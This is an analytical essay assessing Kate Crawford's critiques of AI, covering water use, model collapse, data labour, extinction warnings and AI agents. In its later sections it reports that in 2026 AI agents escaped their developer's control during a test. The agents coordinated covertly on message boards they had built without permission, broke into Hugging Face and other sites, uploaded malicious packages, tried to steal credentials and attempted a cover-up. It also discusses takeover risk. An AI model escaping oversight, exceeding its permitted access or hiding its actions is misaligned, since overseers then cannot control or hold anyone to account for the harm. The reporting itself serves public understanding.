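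National averages don't show how data centres affect local water supplies. In July 2022, shortly before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, Microsoft's data centres in West Des Moines, Iowa, used 11.5 million gallons, 6 percent of the district's water. That is about 370,000 gallons a day, much less than the "millions of gallons daily" that Crawford attributes to the largest data centres. Even so, the Associated Press reported in 2023 that the local utility would consider further Microsoft data centres only if they cut their peak use. The cooling systems there need water mainly in hot weather, when residents also want more.

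Crawford's strongest local case is the air pollution from xAI's Colossus data centre in South Memphis. When the data centre reached the limit of the local grid, the company installed gas generators that emit nitrogen dioxide and formaldehyde. The people nearby, most of them black, already had high rates of asthma. The generators didn't cause those rates, but their emissions could make the asthma worse.

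### Will AI eat itself?

Crawford predicts that slop will eventually ruin the models too: "AI will eat itself, then gradually collapse into nonsense and noise." Researchers call this model collapse.

The loss of rare material starts with sampling. Suppose one sentence in a thousand mentions a certain rare bird. A random sample of a thousand sentences has a 37 percent chance of missing the bird. A model trained only on that sample will not write about the bird, and neither will a second model trained only on the first model's output. Each model also makes mistakes, which the next one learns. After enough rounds, the rare material is gone and the mistakes have accumulated.

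Crawford cites two papers on what happens when AI models are trained on AI output. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write replacements for them, trained the next model on the replacements, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The decline was much milder when they kept a tenth of the original articles in each round. Sina Alemohammad and colleagues (2023) found that the quality or variety of image generators' output fell unless each generation was trained on enough fresh, real pictures. Crawford allows for this condition when she writes "too much of their own outputs", but not when she predicts that AI will eat itself.

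Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of adding synthetic data to the original data instead of replacing it. This is closer to the real web, where old pages mostly stay up. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data each time makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate, the *n*th batch is only 1/*n* of the pool and adds 1/*n*² as much error as the first. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the total error stays below about 1.64 times that of the first generation, however many follow. Their experiments with language and image models also showed no collapse when the data accumulated.

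The leading models have also kept improving since 2022, even as slop spread across the web, so a collapse is probably not already under way. Their improvement is weak evidence about the state of the web, because developers can choose what goes into their training sets. Readers have less choice about what they see, so Crawford's complaint about what slop does to them applies even if the models never collapse.

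### Data work since 2021

Companies that want better material than slop pay people to make and check it. *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (Posada, 2026) draws on interviews with 38 data workers in Latin America, most of them in Venezuela. One family there began labelling images for the platforms Hive and Remotasks during the pandemic. The 13-year-old son started first, on an old school computer, and eventually earned 18 cents. His father, a computer science teacher, made just over $2 on his first day. In December 2020 the whole family earned a record $20 in one day. By the summer of 2021 pay had fallen so far that they could not earn the $5 a week needed to withdraw their money from Hive.

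The family told Posada that they were grateful for the income, which a simple account of extraction would omit. But they could do nothing when the platforms cut their pay. Thirty-eight interviews cannot establish what data workers earn on average, and this family was labelling roads and supermarket products before ChatGPT existed. Evidence more directly related to chatbots comes from Kenya, where workers for the contractor Sama sorted descriptions of murder and child abuse so that OpenAI could make ChatGPT safer. Davis and Stoneman cite *Time*'s finding that some took home $1.32 to $1.44 an hour, when the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52.

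Tubaro (2025), in *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence*, connects this labour to mining, two subjects that Crawford covered in separate chapters. Argentina exports both lithium and data work to the United States. Madagascar exports nickel and cobalt to Japan and South Korea, and data work to France. Many of the Argentine workers are graduates who label data for extra dollars and rely on a main job for social protection. In Madagascar, where data work is often the only job, many young workers live with their parents because the pay doesn't cover the cost of living. In both countries, another employer or the worker's family bears part of the cost of AI's labour. This makes the claim that "others bear the cost" much more exact than it was in *Atlas of AI*. Tubaro finds Crawford's term "extractive industry" too general for measurement.

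Her own paper contains few measurements. It covers two sets of countries, relies on earlier studies, and cannot show how much of the lithium or cobalt goes into AI. The same gap weakened Crawford's account of the Nevada mine. The paper also repeats the five-cars figure as a finding about training a single language model, although Strubell's table had shown otherwise six years earlier.

The argument about labour doesn't depend on the one about minerals. Tubaro quotes a commercial estimate of $3.77 billion for the entire data-work market in 2024. Microsoft's planned capital spending for 2026 is about 45 times as much, so the industry could afford to pay more. Pay stays low because workers in Caracas or Antananarivo have few better offers.

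## Crawford on AGI, extinction warnings and AI agents, 2016 to 2026

Crawford has argued for ten years that fear of future machines draws attention away from harms that AI already causes or worsens, such as low pay and polluted air. She made the argument in June 2016 in a New York Times essay, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had warned that machines smarter than people might threaten humanity, and such warnings had attracted millions of dollars and prompted many conferences. Crawford called this "hand-wringing" a distraction from the sexism and racism in software that already sorted people at work and in the legal system.

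She also wrote, in a passage that Boing Boing reprinted, that the loudest voices on superintelligence were "affluent white men", for whom the biggest threat might be "an artificially intelligent apex predator". Their social position may explain why they noticed this danger and overlooked others, but it is no reason to think the danger is unreal.

Four months later, Crawford was more careful in *There Is a Blind Spot in AI Research*, an article for *Nature*. She and Calo (2016) complained that hypothetical situations had dominated public debate, above all the possibility that a highly intelligent system would rule or destroy us. But they considered thought experiments a valuable response to worries about AI, along with obeying rules and designing for users' values. They thought these three responses were not enough, even together, and wanted researchers to study a system's effects on everyone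 it touches, from its conception to its regulation.

One of their examples was a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It worked well in most situations, but it recommended sending patients with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always sent these patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in its records as needing further care. Finding the cause required knowing the hospital's guidelines.

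The example doesn't fit neatly on the "present harms" side of Crawford's division. The model did well on the measure its makers had chosen, but it had learned something that could have killed people. Those who worry about superintelligence fear this kind of failure in a far more powerful system, so a method for catching it in a hospital might be useful to them too.

### Does extinction talk crowd out other worries?

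Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Different groups read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, its present effects on society, or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms. Participants were much more concerned about present harms than about existential risk.

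Survey participants can worry about two things without giving up either. The experiments did not study foundations, which must choose between grants on a fixed budget, or legislatures, which have limited days in session. A few headlines also can't reproduce the effect of years of news coverage. Crawford's 2016 essay was partly about money and conferences, so the results count more against the popular version of her argument than against her own.

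The evidence on policy is thin. In 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, echoed a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, *AI going rogue?*, 2026). The AI Act that the EU adopted the next year still banned emotion recognition at work, a practice Crawford had spent years criticising. In November 2026, after two months of argument about extinction in American newspapers, a fellow of the AI Now Institute joined a post-election discussion titled "Americans vote down data centers, AI and oligarchy". Voters evidently still cared about data centres despite the talk of extinction. Neither case shows where research money went, and nobody seems to have tested that part of the argument.

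### Enchanted determinism

Crawford's other objection to talk of superhuman machines comes from *Enchanted Determinism* (Campolo and Crawford, 2020). The paper begins with the sociologist Max Weber, who thought that modern people had stopped believing in mysterious forces because they could, in principle, master everything by calculation. Deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, fits only half of this description, because it is calculation but its makers can't fully explain why it works so well. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called it "still a kind of magic". The makers can use this mystery as an excuse when something goes wrong ("how could we have known?"), while high accuracy scores encourage institutions to act on the predictions.

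Campolo and Crawford's best example is a 2018 study in which Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski used a neural network to guess sexual orientation from dating-site photographs, all of white people. The system was right 81 percent of the time for men and 71 percent for women, while human judges managed 61 and 54 percent. Wang and Kosinski concluded that faces contain more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can interpret, and suggested hormones before birth as a cause. Campolo and Crawford reply that accuracy can't establish a cause. It also can't settle whether anyone should build such a system, which matters a good deal in countries where homosexuality is illegal.

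They write that talk of otherworldly intelligence often serves "the interests of their powerful creators". This is the closest Crawford comes in these writings to saying that companies spread fear of extinction for their own benefit, but it isn't very close, because the passage is about admiration for game-playing programs. The article also doesn't treat such talk as mere marketing, since AI's critics use the language of magic too. Thomasen and Kellen (2025), in *Smoke & Mirrors*, put the idea more strongly, saying the critique shows that people use claims of magic strategically to avoid legal or moral responsibility.

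In the conclusion of *Atlas of AI*, Crawford calls utopian and dystopian views of AI "metaphysical twins", because both locate power in the technology itself. She argues that power lies with the companies and states that own AI, and that those who fear a future machine overlord rarely notice how many people existing systems already dominate.

Campolo and Crawford say that enchantment places AI "outside of regulation". People who warn of extinction also stress that nobody understands these systems, but many of them conclude that governments should intervene. David Futrelle (2026) reports in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, an article for *The Nation*, that an Anthropic researcher who resigned with such a warning in September 2026 set off new demands for regulation in Washington.

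Crawford's view also contains a tension. If power lies with institutions, better institutions should be able to put AI to better uses. She rejects this because, she argues, AI's infrastructure skews strongly towards central control. HASTAC's *On Tools and Ploughshares*, a review of her conclusion, calls this passage the weakest in the chapter and mentions projects for publicly governed AI as an alternative. Her argument is plausible for data centres that cost billions, but it makes the technology itself part of the explanation of who has power, which is closer to technological determinism than she would like.

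### Agents as manipulators

In December 2024, Crawford predicted in *AI Agents Will Be Manipulation Engines*, published in *WIRED*, that by 2025 people would commonly talk to a personal agent that knew their schedule, their friends and the places they went. The agent would sound human, so people would trust it and give it access to everything. But it would be designed to serve the company that made it, which could use that trust to steer what people bought, where they went and what they read. She expected this to be harder to notice than advertising or censorship, because users would believe they were the ones asking.

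Crawford quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called AI systems that imitate people "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" and feared that they would lead us into "our own subjugation". He is an odd choice, because she thinks that treating AI as the greatest peril is a mistake. She can answer that the danger in her essay comes from companies using agents to manipulate customers, which is consistent with her view that the power lies with companies.

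The commercial incentive is plausible, since a company that earns money from advertisers would like its assistant to recommend their products. But Crawford cites no study of how much an assistant can change what people buy or think. If the influence is as hard to notice as she says, asking users won't measure it. An experimenter could instead give two groups differently tuned agents and compare what they bought.

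A longer version, *Welcome to the Psychopolitics of AI*, appears on the website of the fashion house Miu Miu. Crawford argues that chatbots destroy any shared reality by giving each person a different answer, and writes that "non-participation hasn't been an option for a while". *Atlas of AI* ended with a call for refusal, but she now recommends ambiguity, inside jokes and "clandestine forms of subversion". Inside jokes seem unlikely to help an Amazon warehouse worker.

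### Barcelona, March 2026

Her remarks at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona in March 2026 were much more practical. Ahmed (2026) reports them for *Fortune* in *AI is capable of remarkable feats. And has the power to kill*. Crawford told a technology industry audience that nobody had yet set the standards for agents and that people in rooms like that one would help set them. She hoped for a technology that is "profoundly useful and helpful", a more optimistic tone than that of *Atlas of AI*.

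Her main concern was responsibility. When an agent does harm, the designer, the company that deploys it, the business customer and the end user can each blame one of the others. Crawford called this a "shell game". Ahmed's article also uses the phrase "accountability laundering" for situations in which no one takes responsibility, though not in a direct quotation from her. She proposed "accountability forensics", systems that trace where decisions are made, and expected regulators to require a chain showing exactly who is responsible and when. She also asked what limits there should be on agents in war.

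In Barcelona, Crawford also objected to comparing agents with human intelligence. One reason was political, since people have used the idea of intelligence to decide "who is valuable and who is not". That is a good argument against ranking people by a single score, but it has no bearing on what a machine can do. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) objects to the term itself, arguing that it was a marketing term from the start and groups together unrelated technologies such as translation software and chess programs. Her objection is somewhat weaker now that a single language model can translate, write code and prove theorems.

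Crawford's other reason was that an agent is "statistical probability at scale". She had described AlphaGo Zero in almost the same words five years earlier. The description may be accurate, but it doesn't limit what an agent can achieve. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents had found the solution in 88 hours, *Live Science* reported. The next month OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof contains a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

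Crawford may well be right that agents and people are "completely different", since ten thousand agents working for 88 hours don't resemble a mathematician with a blackboard. But whether agents count as intelligent doesn't affect whether a proof is correct or a break-in has occurred. Her conclusion in Barcelona is consistent with this, because she said only that people should ask what agents are doing and how to track them.

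### The agents that got out

Those questions became urgent about four months later, in late July 2026, when OpenAI reported that some of its agents had escaped its control during a test and broken into the website of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed break-ins by their own agents. It is unclear whether Crawford has commented on any of this. Futrelle compares the summer's incidents to finding a cockroach in a flat, which usually means there are many more. He says that the agents that broke into Hugging Face showed no superhuman intelligence but were persistent and well coordinated. About 1,200 agents took part, using message boards they had built without permission to plan the attack and an attempted cover-up.

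Crawford wrote in 2021 that dystopians blame algorithms "as though they are independent agents". That was a fair criticism when the algorithm was a risk score that a judge chose to use. It is less fair to people who worry about 1,200 agents that broke into another company and tried to hide it, because the people in charge had lost control of those agents for a time.

The incidents also support Crawford's demand for accountability. OpenAI chose to run the test and was responsible for containing the agents. It acknowledged a break-in at a German wiki only after Reuters had reported one. When researchers found that agents had uploaded malicious packages to a widely used code repository and tried to steal credentials, the company called their actions "benign". But her shell game poorly describes what happened at Hugging Face, because one company had built and was running the agents, so there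 was no customer or end user to blame. The shell game should matter more when a business rents an agent from one company, connects it to software from another and lets its staff give the orders.

OpenAI brought in independent researchers, who produced a 91-page report on the Hugging Face attack. This was much the kind of forensics Crawford had asked for in Barcelona, and it was possible because the agents had left tens of thousands of messages behind. In the opinion of Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers, the incident was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She also warned that future swarms could cover their tracks better. That warning matters more here, because if agents can hide what they did, investigators can't establish which person's decision led to the harm. Crawford's chain of accountability therefore depends on the kind of control that people who fear a takeover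 want to preserve.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) had already connected the two concerns. It argues that risks to people grow as users cede more control to an agent, and are greatest when no human constraints remain. On this view, the agent's autonomy is dangerous and someone is responsible for granting it.

### Who gains from the warnings?

The autumn dispute started when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, resigned. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Futrelle thinks the right response is to be afraid and regulate aggressively.

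The science writer Philip Ball disagrees in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026). The headline in *Prospect* calls extinction a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". Ball argues that technology companies have spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. The claim that AI is dangerously powerful flatters the people who make it. He objects that journalists hardly asked where the claims came from and assumed that the people building AI must know best.

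Companies can profit from such warnings. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, and large firms can afford safety rules that would ruin a small competitor. But Ball's own list of people who issued warnings earlier includes Bostrom, Stephen Hawking, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, none of whom was selling an AI model. He also discusses Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely and called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable". Ball thinks the technology companies now seem to believe their own myth, which would make them mistaken rather than dishonest.

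Staff have also said things that are hard to explain as advertising. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models, and that some insiders wanted training to stop. Stopping would mean giving up the companies' next products, so this is decent evidence of sincerity, though sincere people can still be wrong about the odds. The AI Now Institute, which does not speak for Crawford, criticises the evidence for extinction claims, an objection that would matter even if nobody making those claims had a financial interest in them. In November it described its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, as separating real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" and pointing to the established methods of risk assessment.

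Crawford's employer also has an interest in the question. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, on the company's website, that Microsoft was forming a team to pursue superintelligence. He promised systems that would stay within limits and serve people. A company with that plan might be glad to employ a well-known scholar who tells the public that fear of superintelligence is a distraction. Nothing suggests that this is why Crawford holds the view, which she published nine years before the announcement. But anyone who dismisses Hubinger's warning because Anthropic pays him would have to dismiss Crawford's reply on the same grounds.
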